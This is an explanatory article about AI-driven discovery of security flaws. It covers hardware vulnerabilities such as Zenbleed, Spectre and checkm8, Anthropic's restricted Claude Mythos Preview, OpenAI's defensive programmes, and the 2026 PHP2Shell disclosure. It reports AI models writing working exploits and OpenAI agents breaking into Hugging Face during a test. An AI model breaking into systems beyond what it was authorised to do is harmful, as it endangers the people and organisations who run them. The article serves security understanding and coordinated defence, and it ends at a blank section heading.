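# Sam Altman's October 2026 claim that AI is finding hardware-level security flaws

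## What a hardware-level security flaw is and why it is hard to fix

A hardware-level security flaw is a mistake in a computer's chips, or in the code that manufacturers build into them, that lets someone do what the makers meant to prevent. Most security flaws are in ordinary software, and the maker can correct them by releasing an update. A chip can't be rebuilt after it is sold. Its maker may still be able to change how it behaves, but often can only work around the mistake in a way that slows the computer, and in a few cases can do nothing.

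The difference matters for a claim Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, made in October 2026. He said AI models could find weaknesses in hardware, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says AI May Find Hardware Bugs, and Patching May Not Suffice* (2026). How serious such a discovery would be depends on which part of the machine is at fault and who can still change that part.

### Basic terms

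A vulnerability is a mistake in a system that lets someone do what its makers meant to prevent, such as reading another person's files. "Flaw" and "bug" are looser words for the same thing. An exploit is a working way to take advantage of a vulnerability. A researcher can show that a vulnerability exists without anyone ever developing an exploit for it.

A patch is a software change that removes a vulnerability, and it protects only the machines on which it is installed. A mitigation makes a vulnerability harder to exploit but does not remove the underlying flaw. A mitigation is often the best option available for hardware flaws. Manufacturers mix the two terms. For example, *Cross-Process Information Leak*, a bulletin from the processor maker AMD about one of the flaws described below, lists a "patch" under the heading "Mitigation".

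The CVE Program keeps a public catalogue in which each known vulnerability has its own number, so that everyone can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. The number consists of the letters CVE, a year and at least four more digits, as in CVE-2023-20593. The programme's *About CVE Records* says that an organisation authorised by the programme assigns the number and writes a short description, and the programme then posts the record.

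The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) separately rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. According to NIST, the US standards agency, the current versions rate 4.0 to 6.9 as medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as high and 9.0 or above as critical. In the older version 2, the top rating is "high". The basic score reflects how easily an attacker could use the flaw and how much harm would follow, but not how hard the flaw is to repair, which is a serious gap for hardware.

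Remote code execution means running any command you choose on someone else's computer over a network. Flaws that allow it tend to score near the top of the scale because the attacker can be anywhere. The hardware flaws described below do not allow it on their own. To exploit any of them, an attacker must already have a program running on the machine or have physical possession of it.

Coordinated disclosure is the custom of telling a product's makers about a flaw privately, so that a fix is ready before the public learns of it. It depends on everyone in the supply chain keeping the flaw secret. But in January 2025, the computer maker Asus mentioned a patch for an unannounced AMD flaw on a public update page. Tavis Ormandy, a security researcher at Google, pointed this out on a public mailing list, and AMD and Google officially disclosed the flaw the following month, according to TechTarget's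 *AMD, Google disclose Zen processor microcode vulnerability*.

### The layers of a computer and who can change them

A computer works in layers, and each layer relies on the ones beneath it. Generally, fewer people can fix a mistake in a lower layer than in a higher one.

| Layer | What it is | Who can change it after sale |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The program a person uses, such as a browser or an online shop | Its maker or operator, sometimes within hours |
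| Language runtime | The software that runs programs written in a particular language, such as PHP or Python | The language's developers write the change; whoever runs each server has to install it |
| Operating system | Windows, Linux, iOS and the like, which share out the machine among programs and keep them apart | Its developers, through updates that owners install |
| Firmware and microcode | Low-level code inside a device or processor | The maker of the device or chip, often with the computer's manufacturer passing the update on |
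| Chip design | The arrangement of circuits in the silicon | Nobody, for chips already sold; the maker can correct the next generation |
| Physical behaviour of the chip | How the materials act in use: electric charge, heat, timing | Nobody, for chips already sold |

Some chip flaws can be repaired only because the processor's microcode can be updated. Microcode is the set of low-level instructions inside the processor that control how its circuits carry out program commands. A chip maker can supply new microcode, which the machine loads as it starts, to change how a processor behaves years after it left the factory. This works only if microcode can change the faulty operation. The update usually comes in a new version of the BIOS, the firmware that starts a PC, or in an operating system update, so the chip maker cannot deliver it alone.

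The boot ROM doesn't fit the table well because it is software that can't be changed after manufacture. It is the first code a phone runs when switched on, and Trail of Bits' *Tethered jailbreaks are back* (2019), an analysis by a security company, describes it as "burned in" to the hardware. The boot ROM checks that the next piece of software is genuine before handing over control, and every later check depends on that one. Manufacturers make the code permanent so that an intruder can't rewrite it. But engineers make mistakes in a boot ROM as they do in any other program, and the manufacturer can't correct them later.

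### What "hardware-level" can mean

People use "hardware-level" to mean quite different things. In the strictest sense, a hardware-level flaw is a mistake in the design of a chip's circuits rather than a defect in how the chip was manufactured.

A hardware-level flaw can also be a physical effect that doesn't appear as an error in the circuit diagram. The standard example is Rowhammer, a weakness of memory chips that researchers described in 2014. The cells in a modern memory chip sit so close together that heavy use of one row can disturb the electric charge in neighbouring rows and change the data stored there. Memory and computer makers can reduce the danger, for instance by refreshing the cells more often or adding error correction, but they can't move the cells further apart in a chip already sold.

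In its loosest sense, the term includes bugs in code built into the hardware. One example is CVE-2024-56161, the AMD flaw that Asus accidentally disclosed. AMD's processors did not properly check that a microcode update came from AMD, so an attacker could load their own. Tom's Hardware's *AMD Zen 5 CPUs also affected by microcode vulnerability* lists Zen 1 to Zen 5 as affected, which is five generations of AMD's main processor design. TechTarget notes that an attacker first needed administrator rights on the machine, but in a data centre the company running the server has those rights. AMD sells a feature meant to keep a cloud customer's data private even from that company, and the flaw could defeat it. AMD rated the flaw as high severity. Although the flaw was inside the processor, AMD fixed it with a microcode update, and some systems also needed a firmware update.

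Real cases can also fall into more than one category. In 2026 the research group Paradigm Shift published usbliter8, an exploit for the boot ROM of Apple's A12 and A13 chips. It combines a bug in the circuitry that handles USB connections with a weakness in how Apple configured the firmware, according to CyberInsider's *Unpatchable BootROM exploit for Apple A12 A13 chips now public*. Calling a flaw "hardware-level" therefore reveals very little about its consequences, whether a person or an AI model found it. The maker may be able to fix it within weeks, or it may remain until the last device is scrapped.

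### Three flaws and their repairs

The repair of **Zenbleed**, a flaw made public in July 2023, went fairly well. Ormandy, with help from colleagues at Google, found it in AMD's Zen 2 processors, which were used in desktops, laptops, workstations and servers. Some were sold under names that suggest a later generation. In rare circumstances the chip failed to clear a small internal store properly, leaving one program's data where another program could see it. An attacker able to run an ordinary program on the machine could pick up passwords and encryption keys as other people used them, even across the virtual machines that cloud companies use to keep customers apart.

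Ormandy says in *Zenbleed*, his account of the work, that he found the flaw by fuzzing, which means running many randomly generated inputs and watching for wrong results. Chip makers fuzz their own products extensively, but they had missed this flaw. Ormandy also knew of no reliable way to detect an attack, because an attacker needs no special privileges and makes no unusual requests of the operating system.

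He reported the flaw to AMD on 15 May 2023. The microcode for AMD's server chips is dated 6 June, about three weeks later, and AMD published its bulletin on 24 July. That is quick for a chip flaw. Owners of desktop machines waited longer. AMD gives dates for their firmware from 7 February to 20 March 2024, and 15 April for one line of embedded chips, which are used in industrial equipment. Even then, AMD was delivering the firmware to computer manufacturers, who had to prepare their own BIOS updates for owners to install.

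Ormandy had released working test code with his findings, so for more than six months anyone could look up the flaw while part of the repair was still on its way. In the meantime, a software workaround could switch off the processor behaviour that caused the trouble, but Ormandy warned that it "may have some performance cost" and strongly recommended the microcode instead. AMD rated Zenbleed's severity as medium. The main drawback of the repair was how long it took, mostly because the finished correction had to pass through the chain of companies between AMD and users.

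**Meltdown and Spectre**, from January 2018, were more fundamental because they arose from the methods that make modern processors fast. To avoid waiting for each step to finish before starting the next, a processor predicts which instructions will come next, runs them early, and discards any results it doesn't need. The discarded work left faint traces that a hostile program could use to infer data it had no right to read. Designers had assumed that this work was harmless once discarded. No update can stop a chip from working ahead in this way without giving up much of its speed.

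Three teams independently found Meltdown, and two people independently found Spectre, according to the researchers' own page, *Meltdown and Spectre*. Help Net Security's *Meltdown and Spectre* (2018) reported that one of the finders was Jann Horn of Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown flaws. The flaws' catalogue numbers carry the year 2017, from the months when the finders and manufacturers were keeping the flaws secret. Some information got out, and the press speculated about a serious fault in Intel's processors before the details were public.

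Meltdown potentially affected some designs from ARM, whose processors run most phones, and all but a few Intel processors since 1995, though the researchers had tested it only on Intel generations going back to 2011. Spectre affected almost every desktop, laptop, phone and cloud server, and the researchers confirmed it on Intel, AMD and ARM chips. A malicious program could use either flaw to read passwords, emails and other secrets from the memory of the machine it ran on, which in some clouds might include other customers' data. The researchers could not tell whether anyone had already done so, because an attack leaves no trace in ordinary log files.

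Meltdown was simpler to remedy. The developers of Windows, Linux and Apple's desktop system changed their software to separate the operating system's memory more fully from running programs. The researchers call these changes patches, but strictly they are mitigations, because the processor still has the flaw and the software only hides the sensitive data from it. The separation adds a delay whenever a program makes a request to the operating system, which happens constantly.

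Spectre was harder to exploit but also harder to mitigate. It makes correctly written programs leak their own data, so no single change to the operating system can fix it. Software makers had to change the tools they use to build programs, and could block only the particular exploits they knew of. The researchers chose the name partly because the flaw is hard to fix and, they wrote, "will haunt us for quite some time". They were right, and university researchers later described another way to expose data through Spectre-type weaknesses on all of AMD's Zen processors. AMD responded in a bulletin that the existing guidance still applied.

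How much the mitigations slowed a machine depended heavily on its workload. The University of California, Irvine warned its staff that one projection put the slowdown at 17% to 23%, with heavily loaded servers at particular risk. That was a forecast from the first days, not a measurement, and it is a poor guide to how much an ordinary laptop slowed down. But for a company that rents out computing power, even a much smaller slowdown means buying more machines to do the same work.

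Rushing out fixes also caused problems. Microsoft's January and February 2018 updates for two older versions of Windows contained a new vulnerability that could let an ordinary program take full control of the system, so some users who installed them were arguably worse off for a while. In its *Meltdown and Spectre Side-Channel Vulnerability Guidance*, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, told users of those versions to install a further patch immediately.

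No software update could fix the flaw behind **checkm8** (pronounced "checkmate"), an exploit published on 27 September 2019 by a researcher known as axi0mX. The flaw is in the boot ROM of Apple's A5 to A11 chips, used in every iPhone from the 4S to the X and in various iPads, iPods, Apple Watches and Apple TVs. MacRumors' *Checkm8 Exploit Opens Door to Unpatchable Jailbreak* (2019) put the number of affected devices in the hundreds of millions and described checkm8 as the first published exploit of its type since the iPhone 4 in 2010. Someone with physical access to one of these devices could run software of their choice on it from the moment it started.

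That person could be a thief, but many owners wanted the same power over their own phones so they could install programs that Apple does not allow, which is known as jailbreaking. The danger to everyone else was limited, as Hatleback, Dormann and Manion explained for the CERT Coordination Center, a clearing house for vulnerability reports at Carnegie Mellon University. An attacker had to have the phone in hand and connect it to a computer, and restarting the phone undid the changes. Without the owner's PIN or fingerprint, the attacker could not access the data protected by Apple's separate security processor.

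They said they knew of no practical solution, and that only replacing the device with one that had a different chip would guarantee safety. Apple could not fix the flaw with a firmware update because the code is read-only, so the only remedy was a new phone at the owner's expense. They still scored the flaw's severity at 5.6 out of 10, which is in the medium band. The score was lower because an attack requires physical access to the device, and the lack of a fix did not raise it.

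Replacing the phone did not permanently solve the problem either. An owner who took the advice in autumn 2019 and bought the new iPhone 11 got an A13 chip, which is not vulnerable to checkm8 but is vulnerable to usbliter8.

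## Warnings about AI and security from January to early October 2026

Altman talked about AI and computer security for most of 2026 before he brought up hardware. In January, UC Today's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Warns of Rising Cyber Risks from AI Agents* (2026) reported his view that AI models were now "good enough at computer security that they are beginning to find critical vulnerabilities". At the time, OpenAI was hiring a Head of Preparedness to work on the risks of new models, a senior role that Altman called critical.

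In a post on cyber resilience, OpenAI wrote that it was already planning as though each new model could reach the level its internal rules call "High". A model at that level could write remote exploits for zero-days (flaws a product's makers don't yet know about), even in well-defended systems, or give real help with a stealthy intrusion into a company or an industrial plant.

In a 2025 Stanford University study, which UC Today described alongside Altman's remark, six AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) competed with ten human testers to find flaws in the university's network of about 8,000 devices. Stanford's own agent, ARTEMIS, came second overall. It found nine vulnerabilities, and 82% of its reports were valid. It cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 for a professional. But it missed some flaws that people found and needed hints to find others.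 OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which were not designed for security work, beat only two of the ten people.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Three months later Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, made much larger claims. On 7 April 2026 it announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it would not release the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic said AI could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws.

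Anthropic gave two reasons for restricting access. First, it expected other developers, perhaps including less careful ones, to build similar models before long, and it wanted the makers of important software to fix their products before then. Second, it needed better safeguards to detect and block the model's most dangerous output, and it planned to try these safeguards on a less capable model.

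So Anthropic gave access to a group that included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised them up to $100 million in free use of the model. It also gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software. Anyone can read and reuse the code of such software, and volunteers often maintain it.

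Anthropic described three of the finds in its announcement. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The third was a combination of flaws in Linux that let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine. The maintainers of all three projects had patched the flaws before the announcement.

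*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), published the same day, reported Anthropic's test results. The clearest comparison used flaws in the Firefox browser that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found and Mozilla had since patched. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times.

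They also ran the models on roughly a thousand open-source projects and used a five-step scale to grade the worst crash each model could cause in a project. Opus 4.6 and another earlier model each reached the third step only once. Mythos Preview reached the fifth step on ten fully patched targets, which means it gained complete control over what each program did next.

The model could also exploit known flaws. The team gave it a list of 100 Linux vulnerabilities from 2024 and 2025. It picked 40 that looked exploitable and produced working exploits for more than half of those. This matters because attackers can learn from a patch where the flaw was, and many machines go without the patch for some time.

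The search was cheap by the standards of professional security work. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and turned up several dozen findings besides the main one. After several thousand scans, the model could not take over a Linux machine remotely, although it could take one over from an ordinary account on the machine. The FFmpeg flaw was not critical, and Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to exploit.

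The headline figure of "thousands" of serious flaws is less well supported than the test results. Anthropic hired security contractors to check the model's reports, and they had reviewed 198 by April. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%. If that level of agreement held for the remaining reports, the researchers wrote, Anthropic would have more than a thousand further critical vulnerabilities and thousands of high-severity ones. But Anthropic sends the reports rated most severe to its reviewers first, so the 198 may not have been typical.

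Outsiders could check very little of this at the time, because software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities. Part of the backlog was at Anthropic rather than with the maintainers, because it had people validate the serious reports before sending them on, to avoid swamping the projects. For some of the unpatched flaws, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from its reports. Once it releases a report, anyone can use the hash to check that the text has not changed since April.

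Other users soon got results with the model. MacRumors' *Apple Alerted to macOS Security Vulnerability Uncovered With AI Tool* (2026) described how the security firm Calif used it in April to write code that combined two macOS bugs, giving a program more power over the computer than it should have. By late summer the number of fixes was rising sharply. Apple's late-July update fixed nearly 200 issues, and two versions of Google's Chrome browser together fixed more than 1,000 vulnerabilities, more than the previous 23 releases combined, according to TechSpot. Those totals don't show how many of the flaws Mythos Preview, or AI in general, found.

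Anthropic's lead over other developers was also smaller than its announcement suggested. Schneier (2026), in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, accepted that the model was very good at finding vulnerabilities but pointed out that others were too. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already publicly available, comparable. The company Aisle had reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models. Finding a flaw is easier once someone has published it, so the institute's comparison is the stronger evidence. If that comparison was right, withholding one model could not keep the capability from attackers for long.

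Anthropic itself released a model of the same class to the public in June. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that the Trump administration then moved to restrict access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking it to reverse course. They argued that the restriction weakened American defences. On 6 October Anthropic opened a wider programme, with three levels of access, that let security professionals apply to use its most capable models with fewer blocks on security work.

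### OpenAI and the Defender's Window

Altman's best-known warning of the spring appeared two days after the Mythos announcement. *Sam Altman warns of imminent “world-shaking” cyberattack risk* (Gülen, 2026) summarised an interview Altman had given to the news outlet Axios. Altman said a "world-shaking" cyberattack was "totally possible" within the next 12 months, a weaker claim than the title's "imminent" suggests. He was concerned that powerful open-source models would give many more people the means to carry out attacks, and he made a similar argument about terrorists using AI to create pathogens. He called for companies, platforms and governments to work together on defence.

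OpenAI had its own reasons to talk about large risks that week, having just published a white paper proposing a new US industrial strategy for an age of superintelligence. Kahn (2026) noted in *OpenAI is a drama company. Will that hurt its IPO chances?* that many people saw the paper partly as an attempt to get ahead of a backlash against the industry. On the podcast Core Memory, Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing over Mythos, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. A reader could make the same complaint about his own use of "world-shaking", though a commercial motive doesn't make either warning false.

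OpenAI responded by launching Patch the Planet on 22 June with the security company Trail of Bits. The programme is meant to help the maintainers of open-source projects, who were already receiving more reports of flaws than they could sort through. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), engineers first ask a project's maintainers what help they want. The engineers then use OpenAI's models to look for flaws, reproduce each suspected flaw themselves, and discard duplicates and false alarms before reporting the rest, often with patches. The maintainers decide which patches to accept and how to disclose the flaws. The first participants included Python, the Go programming language and cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data.

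Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that in the first week the teams found hundreds of bugs across 19 projects, filed 51 issues and submitted 64 pull requests (proposed code changes). OpenAI said that maintainers had merged dozens of patches. Engineers also used the models to set up a complete system for fuzzing, or random-input testing, in less than a day, which Trail of Bits estimated would normally take several weeks. But the models produced many false alarms, so engineers had to review every finding by hand.

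OpenAI published results from its wider security work at the same time. Its researchers had confirmed 34 vulnerabilities in the FreeBSD operating system and reported more than ten exploitable ones in Apple's Safari browser after about a week's work. They had also found a Firefox flaw that Mozilla patched two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest in which researchers demonstrate new exploits. Five of the six teams entered to attack Firefox withdrew. The withdrawals suggest that the model had found a flaw skilled people were relying on, which a count of bugs would not show.

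The idea behind this work was that defenders had a temporary lead. In its April cybersecurity plan, OpenAI had already written of turning a "temporary capability lead" into a lasting advantage before malicious actors caught up. The idea became more urgent in July, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Altman discussed the break-in on the podcast Invest Like the Best. In Huxiu's Chinese translation, *Sam Altman谈Kimi、蒸馏和机器人* (2026), he said OpenAI had paused training, and that developers might have to adjust the pace of AI so society had time to strengthen its defences.

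In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman wrote that OpenAI had begun giving its strongest security capabilities only to trusted defenders. Other companies had since released open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with capabilities only a few months behind. The Defender's Window is Brockman's name for the time in between, when defenders can use a capability that most attackers don't yet have. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* adds that defenders have a second advantage because they can give the AI direct access to their own code.

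Brockman advised using the time to find and fix as much as possible. He tried this on his personal website, where a publicly available OpenAI model found 13 issues in about 15 minutes and fixed them in an hour. This is harder at a large company. OpenAI had more than 250 people search its own systems and closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. But 37% of the findings were duplicates, and it discovered that some fixes its engineers had approved had not reached all the machines that needed them.

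The argument depends on attackers really being behind. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were OpenAI's own, so the incident showed what its models could do, but not whether criminals could do the same that month. Brockman presented it as a preview of what ordinary attackers would be able to do in the coming months. US and British officials, who had no models to sell, were also worried. At the Black Hat security conference in August, they expected several "rocky" years in which AI would find and exploit flaws faster than defenders could fix them, according to E&E News' *Cyber experts warn AI is overwhelming their response to system flaws*.

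### The open letter and its critics

On 27 August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, called for a worldwide effort to strengthen cyber defence (Crellin, 2026, *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*). The letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, warned that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread in the coming months and put hospitals and water treatment plants at risk. It told every organisation to make cyber defence an immediate priority for its leaders and asked governments to pay for the defence of essential services that could not afford it.

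The next day AppleInsider's *Sam Altman needs to put up or shut up about AI hacking* (2026) called the letter probably the most "tone-deaf" response possible from companies that had "created a massive problem". It complained that Altman and the other AI companies wanted a public effort to solve a kind of hacking they had all enabled.

The nearest thing to an answer from the companies is in the letter itself. It blames weaknesses that have built up over years, such as old bugs, unpatched software and excessive permissions, most of which the AI companies did not introduce. It also says the AI companies should provide access to models, "significant funding", training and hands-on support, above all to under-resourced defenders of critical infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that this included access to the companies' most capable response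 models during major incidents.

Both sides are partly right. Most of the flaws are older than the models, but Anthropic's own figures show that the models made them much cheaper to find and exploit. The letter included no funding amount or deadline, so AppleInsider's demand that the companies "put up" was reasonable, even though some had already given money and free access. The dispute also extends beyond AI. In a discussion published by the Institute for Security and Technology, the security specialist Bob Lord asked how to shift the burden of staying safe from those who run software back to those who make it.

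### Altman's remarks in September and early October

On 2 September, Altman spoke to Axios at a G20 innovation summit in North Carolina. OpenAI was about to release a model called Astra and was under scrutiny over the Hugging Face break-in. He said "much, much, much more capable models" were coming soon and that the next generation would be "sobering for everybody", according to Allen (2026), in *Axios interview*. He expected progress on safety to set the pace of OpenAI's future releases. But he said he didn't want to go "too doomer", and that things had gone better so far than people had expected. His warning was about AI capabilities in general, and he gave no example of a new kind of security flaw.

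Altman's remark in early October that people must accept "some bad things" was about regulation. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says people need to accept 'some bad things'* that he made it in a Politico interview, while explaining how he differed from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Altman supported strict rules against catastrophic risks and agreed with Amodei's call for the industry to cooperate on slowing the most advanced models. But he would not accept controls tight enough to guarantee no major hacks and no scams, because he thought people would do far more good than harm with the technology. He was judging which risks are worth taking, not predicting a particular attack.

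### Hardware in the earlier warnings

None of these remarks by Altman concerned hardware. The closest anyone came was a single phrase in Anthropic's April report. Carlini and colleagues listed "firmware vulnerabilities that let us root smartphones", meaning take full control of them, among the flaws that Mythos Preview had found in software whose source code is not public. They did not name the phones or say which part of the firmware was at fault. Firmware counts as hardware only in the loosest sense, and makers can update most of it.

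The chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom were launch partners in Project Glasswing, but the tasks Anthropic expected partners to work on, such as testing compiled programs and probing systems for ways in, did not include examining chip designs. OpenAI said its June findings covered every layer of the "software stack", and its examples came from operating systems, networks and browsers. The August letter recommended other protections for systems that an organisation cannot patch without disrupting essential services, which is a different problem from a chip for which no patch can exist.

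In the April report, which was about software, Carlini and colleagues warned that mitigations that work mainly by making an attack tedious may become much weaker, because a model can get through the tedious steps quickly. This also matters for chips, because owners of a flawed chip often have only mitigations to rely on.

The Defender's Window is also a poor fit for hardware. Brockman put the lead over open-weight models at a few months. Even for Zenbleed, a 2023 flaw that AMD could fix, the first firmware for desktop machines came almost nine months after the private report.

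## The PHP vulnerabilities of October 2026

PHP is a programming language for building websites. When someone opens a page on a PHP site, a program on the server builds the page, for instance by fetching an article from a database, and sends it to the visitor's browser. WordPress, Drupal, Joomla and Magento, which many organisations use to publish or sell things online, run on PHP, as does the software behind Wikipedia. On 21 October 2026, Krebs (2026) wrote in *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* that nearly 70% of websites needed to update their core software because of two flaws in PHP.

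The two flaws, CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619, became known together as PHP2Shell. Both are rated critical, with a severity score of 9.2 out of 10. Under the right conditions, someone with no account on a website could use them to run their own commands on its server. Researchers working with AI models found ways to exploit them in the summer of 2026. PHP's developers and a large group of companies then spent about two months privately preparing a fix.

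Both flaws are in the software that runs PHP programs, so an update removes them, and nobody had to replace a chip or accept a slower one. The hard part was installing the update on a very large number of servers before attackers learned how to use the flaws.

### What the flaws allowed

*PHP2Shell*, published by the security company Wiz, classifies all the bugs as memory-safety flaws (Tzadik, Tamari et al., 2026). In such flaws, a program uses memory that it has already released or has not properly prepared. The PHP bugs came from how the language handled fatal errors, especially running out of memory.

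Because the mistake was in PHP itself, a website could be at risk even if its own programmers had made no mistakes. Wiz showed that it could run commands on WordPress, Drupal and Joomla without logging in, and chose those three only as examples. An attacker could also read parts of the server's memory, which might hold passwords, access keys or data from other people's visits.

The two vulnerabilities are two catalogue numbers that cover more than two bugs. Wiz alone reported four exploitable bugs, which share the two numbers because they followed the same pattern. Wiz also knew of further variants.

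Seventy percent of websites use PHP, but some were much easier to attack than others. Wiz's title, which said the flaws affected "70% of the Internet", can therefore give an exaggerated idea of their reach. The PHP Foundation, which pays several of PHP's core developers, reported in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) that researchers had demonstrated a full attack through CVE-2026-109618 on one kind of server with its default settings. On another kind, the attack worked only through the code of particular applications.

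### How old the flaws are

Published ages for the flaws range from two years to "decades". Tzadik and colleagues give both "decades" and "more than a decade" in the same account. They say that at least one flaw affects every PHP version of the last ten years, and that the affected versions go back to 5.4. PHP 5.4 came out in 2012, so the version range supports an age of about 14 years, not "decades", unless older versions have the same problem.

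Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* called CVE-2026-109618 a two-year-old bug. PHP's developers had known about the weakness for two years, but it had existed for longer.

The general idea behind the attack is older than either flaw. The security firm Calif begins its history of the flaws, *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities*, in 2004, when the researcher Stefan Esser found that an attacker could take advantage of the way PHP enforced its memory limit. He didn't publish his exploit because he thought the flaw was too serious. Two companies that sold exploits, Core and Immunity, wrote their own versions and kept them private. In 2020 somebody told the PHP project that certain long inputs could make PHP run out of memory and leave temporary files behind. The problem looked harmless and drew little attention.

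The weakness behind CVE-2026-109618 came up in 2024, during PHP's first external security audit in years, which the security company Quarkslab carried out and the Sovereign Tech Agency paid for. Calif writes that the audit rediscovered the memory problem, and that PHP left it alone because nobody had proved it exploitable. The PHP Foundation says instead that a PHP core developer noticed the first signs while fixing another problem Quarkslab had reported. It says somebody worked out a theoretical attack, but nobody found a practical one, and the developers had other problems whose effects were clear.

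The Foundation also admits that the lack of an exploit only partly explains the delay. PHP's security team drew up several competing fixes. One would have broken existing programs, another risked giving attackers a new way to take a site offline, and a third would have required changes to many third-party add-ons. The team made decisions by consensus and was afraid of choosing wrongly, so the work stopped and restarted for months. The Foundation called this a "structural failure" of both the decision process and resources, and said the team had begun to move towards majority decisions.

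The Foundation's account is the more convincing of the two because the Foundation knows what happened inside the project and is admitting a fault. The delay also limits what the case shows about AI, because a person had seen the weakness two years earlier and a repair in 2024 would have left Calif and Wiz much less to find.

### The discovery in August 2026

OpenAI invited Calif to join Patch the Planet, the programme it had launched in June. Calif picked PHP because a flaw in it would affect many people. Esser put the firm in touch with Volker Dusch, who works on AI security at the PHP Foundation, and the audit began on 30 July 2026.

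Calif's researchers did not expect to find anything critical. Others had already run extensive AI-assisted audits of PHP, and the Foundation had arranged a scan with Claude Mythos earlier in the year. Calif had also searched PHP that year for remaining instances of a different, well-known kind of flaw and found none that worked in a default installation.

This time the researchers used Esser's 2004 findings to decide what to ask. Within a few days they had a first bug and an attack that worked against WordPress. They assumed the first bug would not be the best one, kept looking, and found two more that led to reliable exploits.

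Calif then emailed Dusch and asked to meet urgently. According to Dusch's interview with Barnes (2026), *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, Calif had a minimal exploit running against a test installation, and once PHP's security team saw it, everyone agreed that the problem was real. The PHP Foundation dates the formal report to 11 August and names the reporter as Ryan A, a researcher at Calif.

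OpenAI reported the same underlying cause on the same day. OpenAI ran the programme that Calif was working in, but the Foundation describes OpenAI's report as independent. Wiz reported further ways to attack the weakness on 24 August, and OpenAI reported more on 18 September.

Tom's Hardware reported that AI-assisted researchers had turned the old bug into working exploits in two weeks. Calif's report came only 12 days after the audit started, which supports that timing. The comparison with the human developers, whom the bug had supposedly "stumped" for two years, is less fair. PHP's developers had many other duties and spent much of that time arguing about how to repair the weakness, while Calif was only looking for a way to attack it.

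### Who found which flaw, and what the model did

The organisations involved agree about most of the credit for CVE-2026-109618. They are less specific about CVE-2026-109619.

| | CVE-2026-109618 | CVE-2026-109619 |
|---|---|---|
| PHP core developer | Noticed the first signs in 2024 | No credit claimed |
| Calif | Reported it on 11 August 2026, after work with GPT-5.6 Sol | Shares credit for the pair, in its own history |
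| OpenAI | Reported the same cause independently on 11 August | Shares credit for the pair, in Calif's history |
| Wiz | Found and reported it independently | Found and reported it independently |

OpenAI credits Calif with finding "a critical flaw" using OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, and credits Wiz with independently discovering and reporting both vulnerabilities. Calif says that it, OpenAI and Wiz discovered the two vulnerabilities, but doesn't say who found which. Wiz lists four bugs of its own, two under each CVE number. So Wiz has the clearest individual claim to discovering CVE-2026-109619. Calif was the first to report a working attack through CVE-2026-109618.

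Many news reports gave the credit to AI. Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, called the finding one of the most consequential security discoveries by AI so far. The discovery involved several tasks, and people and models did not contribute equally to all of them.

A person was the first to notice the weakness behind CVE-2026-109618. People also chose PHP as the target, and Calif attributes its success partly to "asking the right questions", which came from a researcher's work 22 years earlier. The model helped them find a place where the weakness could be exploited, which people had looked for in 2024 without success.

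It is hard to tell how much the result depended on the questions. Earlier AI-assisted audits had not led to it, which suggests that a model needed good direction, but those audits may have used weaker models. OpenAI found the same cause on the same day and Wiz reported it within two weeks, so Calif's approach can't have been the only one that worked.

The models' contribution is clearest in the next step, building the exploits. Tzadik and colleagues had to combine several flaws and adjust the attack to each target through repeated testing, which they describe as close to the limit of what human researchers could do in practice. With frontier models, they developed and adapted working exploits for several applications in hours.

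Wiz did not publish a comparison with a team working without AI, so its judgement about the human limit is expert opinion, not a measurement. Esser and two companies exploited a related flaw in 2004 without AI. The models seem to have reduced the time and expertise the work takes. That is still a large change, because defenders often put off repairing a flaw when an attack looks too laborious to be likely, as PHP's developers roughly did in 2024.

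People wrote the fixes. Dusch told Barnes that three developers, Ilija, Arnaud and Jakub, worked on PHP's code day and night while he handled communication. The security team uses AI to check reports and group those with the same cause, but the PHP Foundation says a person makes every decision and works on every patch.

The team's workload had also grown, which the Foundation links to AI-assisted research. Between 1 July and mid-October, the team published 15 numbered vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 other reports that turned out to be invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

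### Two months of private preparation

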